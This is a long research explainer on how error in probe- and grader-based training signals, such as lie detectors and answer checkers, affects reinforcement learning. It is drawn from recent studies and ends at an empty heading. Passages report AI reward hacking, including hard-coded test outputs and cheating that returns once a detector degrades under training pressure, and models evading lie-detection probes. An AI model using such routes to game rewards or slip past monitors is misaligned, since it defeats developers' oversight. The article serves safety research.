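# How Much Measurement Noise an Internal-State Training Signal Can Tolerate

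## Readings of internal states and the errors they contain

An internal-state training signal is a measurement of activity inside a system, such as a language model or a brain, that developers use to train a model. For example, developers might estimate how likely a model is to be lying and lower its reward whenever the estimate is high. Every such measurement contains errors. Some errors only slow training, while others train the wrong behaviour, so how much error a training run can tolerate depends on the kind of error.

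A language model splits text into pieces called tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers for each token, called its activations or hidden state. An internal-state reading is a single number computed from these activations and used as a measure of something, such as deception.

The usual instrument is a probe, a small classifier that developers train on a model's activations to detect one property. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe how Google DeepMind builds the probes that look for cyberattack requests to its Gemini models. They collect texts with yes-or-no labels, run each text through the model, record the activations at one layer near the middle of the stack, and fit a classifier that predicts the label. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, give the formula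 for the simplest version:

P(deceptive) = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of fitted weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. A threshold then turns the score into a verdict. Probes need little extra computation because the model computes its activations anyway. The best probes that Kramár and colleagues built roughly matched a full language model used as a classifier, with less than a ten-thousandth of the computation. They also found that probes trained only on short texts did badly on long ones.

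A lie detector is a probe or other method for detecting lies. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, define a lie as a false statement that the model makes while believing it to be false, which excludes honest mistakes. It is hard to check what a model believes, and other researchers use different definitions. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, call a response deceptive if it directly contradicts earlier material in the conversation. For von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, a model lies whenever it contradicts what it asserts in its default assistant role, even if it is playing a flat-earther. The same verdict can therefore be correct under one definition and wrong under another, so a detector's error rate means little unless one knows which definition was used to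 label the data.

### Why anyone trains on a reading

One reason to use probe scores as a reward is that labels are expensive. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) wanted to train a mid-sized model, Gemma-3-12B, to retract or correct facts it had made up. Checking a correction properly took a stronger model with web search. They had the stronger model grade a sample of corrections, trained probes to predict its grades, and used the probes' scores as the reward. Scoring a correction with the probes cost about a ninetieth as much as checking it with the stronger model.

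The other reason is that a model's activations may contain information that never reaches its output. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested three models on about 1,700 factual questions, sampling 1,000 answers to each. A linear classifier on the hidden states ranked correct answers above wrong ones better than the model's own output probabilities did, by an average of 40% in relative terms, with a range from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. These were trivia questions, and the result doesn't guarantee that deception is equally easy to detect from activations. But it does make it reasonable to look there for errors that a person reading the output would miss.

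Brain recordings are similar readings taken from a different system. Electroencephalography (EEG) picks up electrical activity through the scalp, functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, and electrodes in animals can record single neurons. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) reviews proposals to fine-tune AI systems on such data. Unlike a probe reading from the model in training, a brain recording comes from a system that updates to the AI model do not alter.

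### Where a reading enters training

Developers can use a reading at several points in the training process:

- As a term in the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. The training algorithm computes gradients through the probe, meaning that it works out for every weight in the model which small change would lower the probe's score. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, distinguish this direct optimization from the use of a probe in a reward.
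- As a reward or penalty. The algorithm sees only the score of each finished response, with no gradient through the probe. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, train a coding model on R − λψ, where R is 1 if the code passes the visible tests, ψ is a detector's score between 0 and 1, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Their target is reward hacking, which means earning reward through a flaw in the task without doing what the designers intended. Hard-coding the expected test outputs is an example. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) credits Papadatos and Freedman with early evidence that penalizing a probe's predictions can reduce sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.
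- As an aid to labelling. Cundy and Gleave train a lie detector on a small set of expensive labels and run it over the remaining data. Cheap labellers handle most responses, and expensive ones review whatever the detector flags. The detector never touches the training algorithm, but its mistakes reach the model through the labels.
- As a filter, which drops flagged examples from training and does not punish them.
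- As a target to match, as when developers train a model's representations to resemble brain recordings.

The training method also matters because it determines how actively the model searches the space of responses. Many of the experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) break into four steps in *Rate or Fate?*. The model samples several answers to one prompt. A grader gives each answer a reward r. The algorithm computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from r and dividing by the group's standard deviation. It then updates the model to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

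Because advantages are relative, an error on one answer changes the credit the others receive. Suppose one answer in a group of four is correct and the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58 each. If the grader wrongly rewards one of the incorrect answers, that answer and the correct one both have an advantage of 1, so the correct answer loses over 40% of its credit.

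Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on fixed pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The model generates no new answers during training, so it has little opportunity to find ones that the detector gets wrong. Under GRPO, such an answer earns a reward as soon as the model samples it, and then becomes more common. Cundy and Gleave compared the two methods with the same detectors and found very different rates of deception.

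Many training runs also include a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model's behaviour. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's response probabilities have moved from the reference model's, multiplied by a coefficient β that developers choose. A large β preserves whatever honesty the reference model has, but it also limits how much the model can learn from the signal, whether the lessons are good or bad.

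### Measuring the error

Suppose 100 of 1,000 responses are deceptive, and a detector flags 80% of the deceptive responses (its true positive rate, or TPR) and 5% of the honest ones (its false positive rate, or FPR).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Honest | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The detector classifies 935 of the 1,000 responses correctly, an accuracy of 93.5%. But only 80 of its 125 flags are correct, a precision of 64%. If each flag brings a penalty, 36% of the penalties fall on honest responses.

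Accuracy is a poor summary here because honest responses are so common. A detector that never flags anything has an accuracy of 90%. One with a TPR of 50% and an FPR of 1% has an accuracy of 94.1%, higher than the detector in the table, even though it misses half of the deceptive responses. Accuracy also changes with the mix of responses, and training is meant to change that mix. If half of the responses were deceptive, the detector in the table, unchanged, would have an accuracy of 87.5% and a precision of 94%.

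Youden's index, J = TPR − FPR, does not depend on the mix. For the detector in the table, it is 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75. J is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one at chance, and a negative J means that the detector flags good responses at a higher rate than bad ones. Rad and colleagues apply J to graders that reward correct answers, and J is the same whether one counts rewards for good answers or flags on bad ones. Some papers report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on bad and good cases, which equals (1 + J)/2.

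J belongs to one threshold. Two other measures describe the score before anyone has chosen a threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting half. The other measure, d′, is the distance between the average scores of bad and good cases in units of their standard deviation. If both sets of scores follow normal distributions with equal variance, each measure determines the other. The difference between one bad and one good score is then normal with mean d′ and variance 2 (in the same units), and the chance that it exceeds zero is

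AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Under that assumption the detector in the table has a d′ of about 2.49 and an AUROC of about 0.96.

Under the same assumption, even a score with an AUROC of 0.95 catches only half of the bad cases at an FPR of 1%. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) found something similar with real data. Its best probe had an average AUROC above 0.95 on development data, but caught 43% of the cases at an FPR of 1%.

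Real scores can also depart widely from the normal model. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) built a probe to detect false reports by AI agents, and it had an AUROC of 0.979. The formula predicts a TPR of about 71% at an FPR of 1% for that AUROC, but the probe caught only 18.9% of cases. It caught 56.8% at an FPR of 2% and all of them at 5%. The comparison is rough because there were only 37 deceptive runs and false alarms were counted per turn, not per run. Still, a small change of threshold took the probe from missing most deceptive runs to catching all of them.

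Thresholds can also be wrong. Cooney and colleagues re-ran the deception probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), which had a reported true positive rate of at least 96% at a false positive rate of 1%. They found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and after they corrected it, the true positive rate was 73.2%.

### Four kinds of error

Two detectors with the same J can affect training quite differently. Wong and colleagues found that a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted its success during training. A large part of the explanation is whether the monitor's mistakes follow a pattern.

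A random error is one that occurs independently on each reading. For example, a grader makes random errors if it reverses its verdict whenever a ten-sided die shows a 1. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) models random errors as flipped verdicts, with one fixed probability for correct answers and another for incorrect ones. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors with such errors by flipping true labels at random, which leaves "no pattern for the model to learn".

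A persistent error is tied to one example and recurs whenever training uses that example. For instance, a probe might score an honest but sarcastic reply as a lie. Because the probe is a fixed formula, it gives the same wrong score for the same activations every time, so averaging repeated readings does not help. Brain recordings are different, since a second recording of the same person viewing the same picture contains new noise. Automatic code graders can make errors similar to the probe's. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports a grader that looked harmless on average, but nearly half of the reward it gave wrongly went to real bugs, concentrated on predictable tasks.

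A patterned error depends on features of the response, so training can push a model toward responses that produce it. Von Klinski and colleagues put eight existing lie-detection probes through three tests in which truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it. In one test, the model has to put the answer to a sum in square brackets, but the correct answer breaks this format and a wrong answer follows it. Many of the probes tracked compliance with instructions or the likelihood of the response, and every probe failed at least one test. A model trained against such a probe can improve its score by becoming more compliant without becoming more truthful.

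A detector's errors can be systematic enough to reverse its rankings. Moustafa and colleagues trained a logistic probe that had an AUROC of 0.84 on lies about whether the model was human or an AI. The same probe scored 0.13 on cases where the model denied having hazardous knowledge, so it ranked the honest response as more deceptive in about 87% of pairs.

Errors can also grow during training. Jiang and colleagues penalized a coding model using a simple detector based on word frequencies in its text, not on its activations. The detector's AUROC on the model's passing solutions fell from 0.96 to 0.14 by step 240, and cheating returned to 46% of those solutions. An activation probe not used in training still flagged 96% of the cheating solutions. Rad and colleagues' theory allows error rates to change over time in this way.

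A detector may lose accuracy even when nobody trains against it. Cooney and colleagues compared prompted lies with lies by models they had fine-tuned to hide something. For detectors that used activations or output probabilities, median balanced accuracy fell from 0.81–0.85 on the prompted lies to 0.50–0.65 on the fine-tuned models' lies, which corresponds to a fall in J from 0.62–0.70 to 0–0.30.

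### What counts as helping

A signal helps if the model ends up better than it would have after the same training without the signal, counting both the targeted behaviour and performance on the main task. The comparison has to be with that run because a model can improve on its starting point for reasons unrelated to the signal. Wong and colleagues use several baselines: the model before training, a model trained with the loophole closed, and a model trained with the loophole open and no monitor.

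Both counts are necessary because a penalty can suppress bad behaviour by suppressing everything. The 45 false alarms in the table are honest responses that training would discourage. Jiang and colleagues therefore report both the share of passing solutions that cheat and the share of all attempts that pass honestly. When they used one of their activation probes as a strong penalty, the first figure fell from 85.1% to 1.5% and the second rose from 8.3% to 30.8%. Both figures improved, although the prompts explicitly permitted shortcuts and the rates would be different elsewhere. When one figure improves and the other gets worse, whether the signal helped depends on how much harm the bad behaviour does and how valuable the lost performance was.

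## Random and persistent errors in a reward

Suppose each label in a training set is wrong with the same probability f, independently of everything else. A learner can still find the right rule if f is below one half, though it needs more examples. Dana Angluin and Philip Laird proved this for classification in *Learning From Noisy Examples* (1988). Their learner has a finite list of N candidate rules, one of which is correct. It draws labelled examples and picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels.

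To see why this works, compare the correct rule with one that errs on a share ε of cases. The correct rule disagrees with a label only when the label is wrong, so its disagreement rate is f. The flawed rule disagrees when either the rule or the label is wrong, but not both, so its rate is

f(1 − ε) + (1 − f)ε = f + (1 − 2f)ε

With clean labels the flawed rule would look worse by ε. With noisy ones it looks worse by only (1 − 2f)ε. The average of m examples fluctuates by roughly 1/√m, so the number of examples needed to detect a gap grows as one over the gap squared. Angluin and Laird showed that

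m ≥ 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2f)²)

examples are enough to find a rule with an error of at most ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Compared with clean labels, a flip rate of 10% multiplies this number by about 1.6, a rate of 40% by 25, and a rate of 49% by 2,500. At 50% the labels contain no information and no number of examples helps.

The learner succeeds even if the wrong labels are never redrawn, because it sees many different examples whose errors are independent of one another.

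### The same factor in GRPO

Rad and colleagues worked out what random grading errors do under GRPO, where the model writes the answers itself. Consider a single prompt, and let p be the probability that the model gives a bad answer. The grader rewards good answers with probability a and bad answers with probability b, so J = a − b. If the flips are symmetric, a is 1 − f, b is f, and J is 1 − 2f, the factor in Angluin and Laird's theorem. The derivation has four steps:

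1. The average reward is q = (1 − p)a + pb = a − Jp. Rewards are 0 or 1, so their standard deviation is σ = √(q(1 − q)).
2. GRPO subtracts q and divides by σ, so a good answer's expected advantage is (a − q)/σ = Jp/σ, and a bad answer's is (b − q)/σ = −J(1 − p)/σ. The gap between them is J/σ.
3. Let a single adjustable number z set p through the logistic function. Each update moves z by the learning rate η times the average of the advantage multiplied by the slope of the answer's log-probability. The slope is 1 − p for a bad answer and −p for a good one. Weighting each by how often it occurs gives an average of −p(1 − p)J/σ.
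4. A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much.

Putting these together, with t counting updates,

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

Apart from J and the minus sign, everything on the right side of the equation is positive. When J is above 0, the share of bad answers falls toward zero, and noise affects only how fast. When J is 0, the share stays the same on average. When J is below 0, the model gets worse the longer it trains. If the model can be right or wrong in several distinct ways, the equation gains another positive factor, which affects only the speed of the change. This factor is smaller when the answers are spread over many of those ways.

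Rad and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, with 10,239 Python problems for training and 594 for validation. They checked each program with unit tests, then flipped the pass/fail results at chosen rates. They ran each setting five times for 1,410 updates, with eight answers per group and no KL penalty. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on its first attempt.

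| J | Wrong programs rewarded | Correct programs rejected | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The change is in the direction the equation predicts. The two settings with a J of 0.3 gave different results, and σ may explain why. For a prompt the model solves 12.8% of the time, σ is about 0.19 if the grader only rejects correct programs and 0.44 if it only accepts wrong ones. With these values, the equation predicts that learning is about 2.3 times as fast in the setting that did better.

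The collapse at J = −0.1 is harder to reconcile with the equation, which implies less than a tenth of the speed of clean training. Rad and colleagues suggest that programs cut off at the length limit may have contributed. The training software gave these programs a reward of zero, which would have made J lower than the experimenters intended.

Two other groups found similarly mild effects from random errors. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two models on decimal arithmetic with a checker that randomly accepted wrong answers or rejected right ones. Moderate error rates delayed training but did not change the final result much. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on basic Python problems. At flip rates up to 20%, average scores late in training stayed within one point of the clean run.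 The 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so a loss larger than one point is quite possible. At 40% and above, performance dropped substantially.

### How much longer a noisy run takes

Late in training, when few bad answers remain, (1 − p)² is close to 1 and σ settles at σ₀ = √(a(1 − a)). The equation then has a simple solution:

p ≈ σ₀ / (ηJt)

With 10% symmetric flips, σ₀ is 0.30 and J is 0.8, so σ₀/J is 0.375. With 40% flips, σ₀ is 0.49 and J is 0.2, so σ₀/J is 2.45. Reaching the same residual error therefore takes about 6.5 times as many updates with 40% flips as with 10%. The table covers other flip rates and includes the corresponding example requirement from Angluin and Laird's theorem.

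| Flip rate | J | Updates (10% flips = 1) | Examples in the theorem (10% flips = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 3.1 | 4 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 6.5 | 16 |
| 45% | 0.1 | 13.3 | 64 |

The solution applies only if the grader rejects some correct answers. If it rejects none, p falls much faster, as 4/(η²Jt²). Almost every answer in a group then earns a reward, so a rare bad answer that earns none receives a large negative advantage. Even a small rate of wrongly rejected answers removes this effect.

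The last two columns of the table differ because the equation describes average motion and leaves out sampling noise. A real run estimates each advantage from a handful of answers, and Rad and colleagues note that the resulting fluctuations shrink only with the square root of the group size. Over n updates, the drift grows in proportion to nJ and the fluctuations in proportion to √n. For a prompt that the model gets right half of the time, σ is 0.5 at any symmetric flip rate. Raising the flip rate from 10% to 40% then requires 16 times as many samples for the drift to stand out equally well from the fluctuations, as in the theorem. The figure of 6.5 is therefore best read as a minimum.

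Slower learning also means a worse model when a developer can run only a fixed number of updates. In Rad and colleagues' experiments, the noisy runs ended with lower accuracy than the clean one. They describe noise as changing how fast a model learns and not its eventual performance, but they say they cannot tell where the curves would have ended up with more training.

A KL penalty makes the loss permanent, because training settles where the penalty balances the push from the reward. Under a strong penalty, Rad and colleagues' approximation makes the improvement over the reference model proportional to J/σ. Halving J while σ stays about the same therefore halves the improvement, and a longer run doesn't recover it. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, Gupta and Joshi (2026) use this to explain the much larger losses in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, where random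 flips lowered performance by between 0.2 and 30.7 points. Those runs had a fixed number of passes over the data and a KL penalty. They also lacked clipping, the usual limit on how far one update can move the model, and restoring it in a short test raised the noisy baseline by about 6 points.

Finally, the model never solves some prompts. If p is exactly 1, the equation gives no movement, because there are no good answers to reinforce. With a perfect grader, every answer in the group gets the same zero reward, so GRPO makes no update. But a noisy grader that accepts 10% of wrong answers has a 57% chance of rewarding at least one in a group of eight wrong answers, and the update then reinforces the ones it accepted. This would happen often when training on a set of very hard prompts.

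### The dispute over wrong answer keys

Two papers from 2025 suggested that models can tolerate far more error in their rewards than most people would have guessed. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on maths problems using PPO, an older reinforcement learning method that estimates expected rewards with a second network. They reversed the rewards for every answer to a random share of the questions. With rewards reversed on 40% of questions, the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%. It reached 75.85% with clean rewards, while training collapsed when rewards were reversed on 50% of questions.

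*Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) reports that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with randomly assigned rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Rewarding the model for matching an answer key made up of its own wrong answers raised the score by about 24 points.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked that answer key. In a random sample of 20 supposedly wrong answers, 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the key listed only one. For others, the checking software had failed to recognize the same answer in a different format. Zhu and Kang used GPT-5 Pro to list every valid answer to each problem and GPT-5 to judge whether answers were equivalent. They inspected samples by hand and revised GPT-5's instructions until a sample of 100 contained no errors. They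 removed 16.4% of the set, which left 12,769 problems with answers that were actually wrong.

They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on this key and on a clean one. Accuracy with the wrong key was 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on problems from the AIME and 8.5 lower on problems from the AMC, two American maths competitions. Training on the wrong key worked no better than rewarding any answer placed in the required box. When they mixed clean and wrong answers, the average drop in accuracy grew steadily with the share of wrong ones, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. They found no rate below which the noise was harmless.

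Their other experiment used errors that people had made in BIRD, a dataset for Text2SQL, the task of turning a question in English into a database query. Zhu and Kang took 600 of its training examples, found mistakes in 372, and corrected them. Across five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters, training on the original examples gave 5.7% to 12.1% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones. This is the most practically relevant result in the dispute because nobody designed the errors. The error rate, 62%, was much higher than most developers would knowingly accept.

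Correct entries in the answer key can't explain all of Shao and colleagues' results, because a random reward doesn't depend on the key. Gupta and Joshi report three competing explanations for the gains from random rewards. One is that clipping amplifies behaviors the model already has. Another is that stronger models can improve under almost any reward. The third is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had been trained on the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reproduce the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested coin-toss rewards, inverted rewards and rewards for matching the model's most common wrong answer. According to Gupta and Joshi, only correct rewards gave stable gains on a benchmark the model could not have been trained on.

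Lv and colleagues' follow-up also weakens the case for robustness. They rewarded the model for using phrases such as "First I need to" and didn't check its answers. Accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at 70.21% before declining. If a reward that ignores correctness can produce most of the improvement, then a small loss when 40% of the verdicts are flipped shows little about how well the model learned from the verdicts. A fair comparison sets that loss against what the model gains beyond learning to format its answers and write out its reasoning, and by that measure the noise did much more damage.

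### Why the results differ

Suppose one grader reverses 20% of its verdicts at random, independently for each answer. Another judges every answer correctly on 80% of the prompts and incorrectly on the other 20%. Both reward 80% of good answers and 20% of bad ones, at least if all prompts are equally hard, so both have a J of 0.6.

With the random grader, J is 0.6 on every prompt, so the share of bad answers falls on all of them. With the other grader, J is 1 on 80% of prompts and −1 on the other 20%. If the model learned each prompt separately, it would end up right on the 80% and wrong on the 20%, however long it trained. The outcomes differ even though the average J is the same, because the equation applies to one prompt at a time.

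A wrong entry in an answer key has a similar effect. The correct answer never earns a reward, so a is 0, while a wrong answer earns one if it matches the entry. J is therefore −b, where b is the share of the model's wrong answers that match. It stays negative each time the prompt comes up, however much clean data there is on other prompts.

This explains much of the disagreement, but not why Lv and colleagues' model did so well. They reversed whole questions, so J was −1 on 40% of them. The model did well partly because a language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so what it learns on one question affects its answers to others. Lv and colleagues chose the reversed questions at random, so the harmful updates had nothing in common and partly cancelled out. The model also had little chance to memorize the reversed questions. At 128 questions per update, the 150 updates in their plots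 cover at most 19,200 of the 57,000 training questions, so the model need not have seen any question twice. This is close to Angluin and Laird's setting, which has many different examples with unrelated errors and a test on new cases.

Plesner and colleagues also flipped the results for an entire group of answers at once, but they drew the flips afresh whenever a prompt came up again. Reversing a whole group turns each advantage A into −A, so its average over many draws is (1 − 2f)A, and every prompt pushes in the right direction in the long run. Flipping individual answers did more harm. At a 10% flip rate, the best validation score was 0.864 with individual flips and 0.891 with whole-group flips, compared with 0.900 for clean training. There were only two runs with individual flips, but a second model showed a similar gap. Lv and colleagues had flipped whole questions because they assumed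 that flipping individual answers would hardly matter.

Zhu and Kang's wrong answers differ from Lv and colleagues' in two ways that should make them more harmful. First, they all come from the model's own mistakes, and a model that makes an error on one problem is likely to make it on similar ones, so the harmful updates reinforce each other. The model matched these wrong answers easily, earning an average reward 149% higher than on clean data. Second, the wrong answers were repeated over three passes of about 200 updates each. The run with only wrong answers peaked at around update 200, when the model began to see the same answers again, and then declined. Zhu and Kang didn't vary the source of the errors and the number of passes separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

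Later work is consistent with this account and suggests that the title of Zhu and Kang's paper is too strong for moderate error rates. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct answers with the model's most frequent wrong answer, which should make b as large as a single wrong entry can make it. In most of its seven combinations of model and subject, test performance with up to 30% of answers wrong stayed close to the result of training on correct answers. With 70% wrong, Qwen models kept some of their gains on maths and science. Llama fitted the wrong answers nearly as fast as the right ones, and the combinations that learned the clean training set fastest were the least robust, as one would expect if memorization causes the loss in performance.

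The average J helps explain the 70% figure. If a share w of the stored answers is wrong, and a share b of the model's wrong answers matches the stored one, the average over prompts is (1 − w) − wb. When w is 70%, this is positive as long as b is below about 43%. The 16.4% of answers that are correct in Shao and colleagues' key could matter for the same reason, because they make the average positive if b is below about 20%.

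*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) similarly distinguishes active wrong labels, which the model can produce, from inactive ones, which it cannot. An active label has a negative J, while an inactive one has a J of 0 and only wastes the prompt. The paper also finds that accuracy on clean and mislabelled examples improves similarly early in training and diverges later, and it uses this pattern to correct labels during the run.

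J alone did not predict one of Zhu and Kang's results. They also tried random whole numbers as the stored answers. The model would almost never match these, so J should be about 0 and accuracy should hardly change. Instead, accuracy fell to between 6.7% and 27.8% below the untrained model's. A possible but speculative reason is that GRPO gives too much weight to rare rewards. A single match in a group of 16 answers has an advantage of about 3.9, and matches come mostly from guesses.

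Persistent errors don't always make J negative. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* studied Python problems whose tests let some wrong programs through every time. Correct programs still passed, so J could not fall below 0 on any problem. According to Gupta and Joshi, the faulty tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points while accuracy on held-out problems changed by only 0.20. A developer therefore needs to know on how many prompts, if any, bad answers score higher than good ones, which an average error rate doesn't show.

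### Correcting the reward for known error rates

If the grader's error rates are known, it is possible to undo the shrinkage. The simplest correction replaces each reward r with

(r − b) / J

Suppose a grader flips 40% of rewards at random, whether the true reward is 1 or 0. Replacing each observed 1 with 3 and each observed 0 with −2 restores the averages that a perfect grader would give. A good answer gets the higher reward 60% of the time, so its average is 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 2 = 1. A bad answer gets it 40% of the time, so its average is 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 2 = 0.

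The correction has to be applied after GRPO computes its advantages, because computing them would cancel an earlier correction. Applied afterwards, it mostly makes the updates larger. Egashira and colleagues describe one such method as "effectively a change in learning rate". The correction restores the average speed of learning but amplifies the fluctuations by the same factor, so it can't recover information that the flips destroyed.

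Gupta and Joshi describe two versions of the correction, which Cai and colleagues (2025) developed in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. The backward correction uses both error rates and becomes unstable as J approaches 0. The forward correction needs only the rate at which the grader rejects correct answers, which developers can estimate during training by sending about 10% of the rejected answers to a small second model. When the grader rejected correct answers because of their format, the forward correction raised accuracy from 20.4 to 31.2. With real graders, the gains were 1.2 to 2.8 points. *Noise-corrected GRPO* reported gains of up to 6.7 points on maths, using error rates estimated from a labelled sample.

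Zhu and Kang gave the forward correction the true share of wrong answers, which should help it perform at its best. With half of the answers wrong, the forward correction and four other modified algorithms all remained 3.1 to 7.3 points below clean training, and none beat ordinary GRPO by more than 2 points across all the benchmarks. On the Text2SQL data, models trained with the forward correction were 5.1% to 16.3% behind those trained on corrected examples.

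One would expect this if J varies between prompts, because the correction uses a single set of error rates for the whole dataset. On a prompt where the stored answer is wrong, the correct answer still gets less reward than a wrong answer that matches the stored one, and scaling up both rewards strengthens the push toward the wrong answer. Fixing this would require identifying the affected prompts, and it would then be simpler to correct or remove them.

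### From answer checkers to probes

All of these experiments corrupted a program or model that checks answers. None used a probe on activations, so applying the results to probes is an inference. The equation doesn't depend on where the reward comes from, and a thresholded probe has a J like any other grader. It is less certain which experiment's errors are most like a probe's.

A probe's errors are persistent, so they are unlikely to resemble redrawn flips. If a probe mistakes sarcasm for lying, J may be negative on every prompt that invites sarcasm, even if the probe does well on average. The encouraging results at flip rates of 20% or 30% therefore don't justify using a probe with the same error rate. Zhu and Kang's experiments are probably a better guide, although a probe can also make patterned errors, which training can increase. Egashira and colleagues found that when a checker accepted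 wrong answers containing a particular word, accuracy could collapse even if false acceptances were initially very rare.

Errors in brain recordings are random at first, but once developers store one recording per stimulus and train on it repeatedly, its noise is as persistent as a wrong answer in an answer key. Recording more stimuli would help in the way Angluin and Laird's theorem describes, so long as the errors are unrelated. Recording each stimulus several times would also help, but making more passes over the same recordings would not.

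A positive J also guarantees less for a lie detector than for an answer checker. In these experiments, the checker's noisy verdict was the only reward for correctness, whereas a detector's penalty may have to outweigh a reward the model can earn by misbehaving.

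## Penalties on activations when the direction is slightly wrong

Some training methods act on a model's activations instead of using verdicts on finished answers. They do this along a direction that developers associate with a trait such as sycophancy. Developers estimate this direction from a limited number of examples, so it differs somewhat from the true one, and the error stays the same throughout training.

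Most of the relevant experiments concern emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrowly harmful data, such as code with security holes, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers try to prevent this broad change while still letting the model learn the narrow task.

### Three uses of a direction

Let v̂ be a unit vector in the estimated direction, and let h be a layer's activations for one token. The projection v̂·h is how far h extends along v̂. Developers can penalize this number, set it to zero or add to it.

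Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, describe an early penalty. They worked with a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people will prefer, because such models often favour answers that agree with the user. They trained a linear probe on about 400 labelled examples to read the reward model's activations and produce a score S, which is positive for sycophantic answers. Then they replaced the reward R with

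R − λS

and chose λ so that the penalty varied three quarters as much as the reward. A separate language model wrote up to 32 comments on each of 300 poems, and they kept the comment with the highest score. With the original reward, choosing from more comments made the winners depend more on whether the user had claimed to like the poem. With the penalty, it made them depend less.

This was a mild test, because no weights changed after the probe was in place, so neither network could adapt to it. Choosing the best of 32 answers can also move a model's output by a KL divergence of at most 2.5 nats. Papadatos and Freedman warned that probes can be brittle. Later researchers, including Jiang and colleagues, used probe penalties during training.

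Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, put the penalty directly in the loss. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into tens of thousands of features called latents, each with its own direction. Their method has four steps:

1. Fine-tune one copy of the model until it is misaligned, and find the latents whose average activity changed most.
2. Add each latent's direction to the original model's activations and subtract it from the misaligned model's. Keep latents that cause misalignment in the first case and reduce it in the second.
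3. Rank these by how much they change behaviour before the text becomes incoherent, and keep the best 20.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy with an extra loss: λ times the squared distance that each latent has moved from its value in a frozen copy of the original model. Only movement in the harmful direction counts.

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes the direction. On every forward pass during training, the method replaces h with

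h − (v̂·h)v̂

and computes the loss from the result. The model has to fit the data without using v̂, and the gradient contains no push along it at that point. After training, developers switch the removal off and use the model normally. If training went as they hoped, the model has learned the task in a way that doesn't involve the trait.

Preventative steering, which Chen and colleagues proposed in *Persona Vectors* (2025), does the opposite. They average a model's activations over responses that show a trait, subtract the average over responses that don't, and add a multiple of this difference to h throughout fine-tuning but not afterward. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this prevents the trait because the model no longer needs to shift along that direction to fit the data.

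### How far off the estimate is

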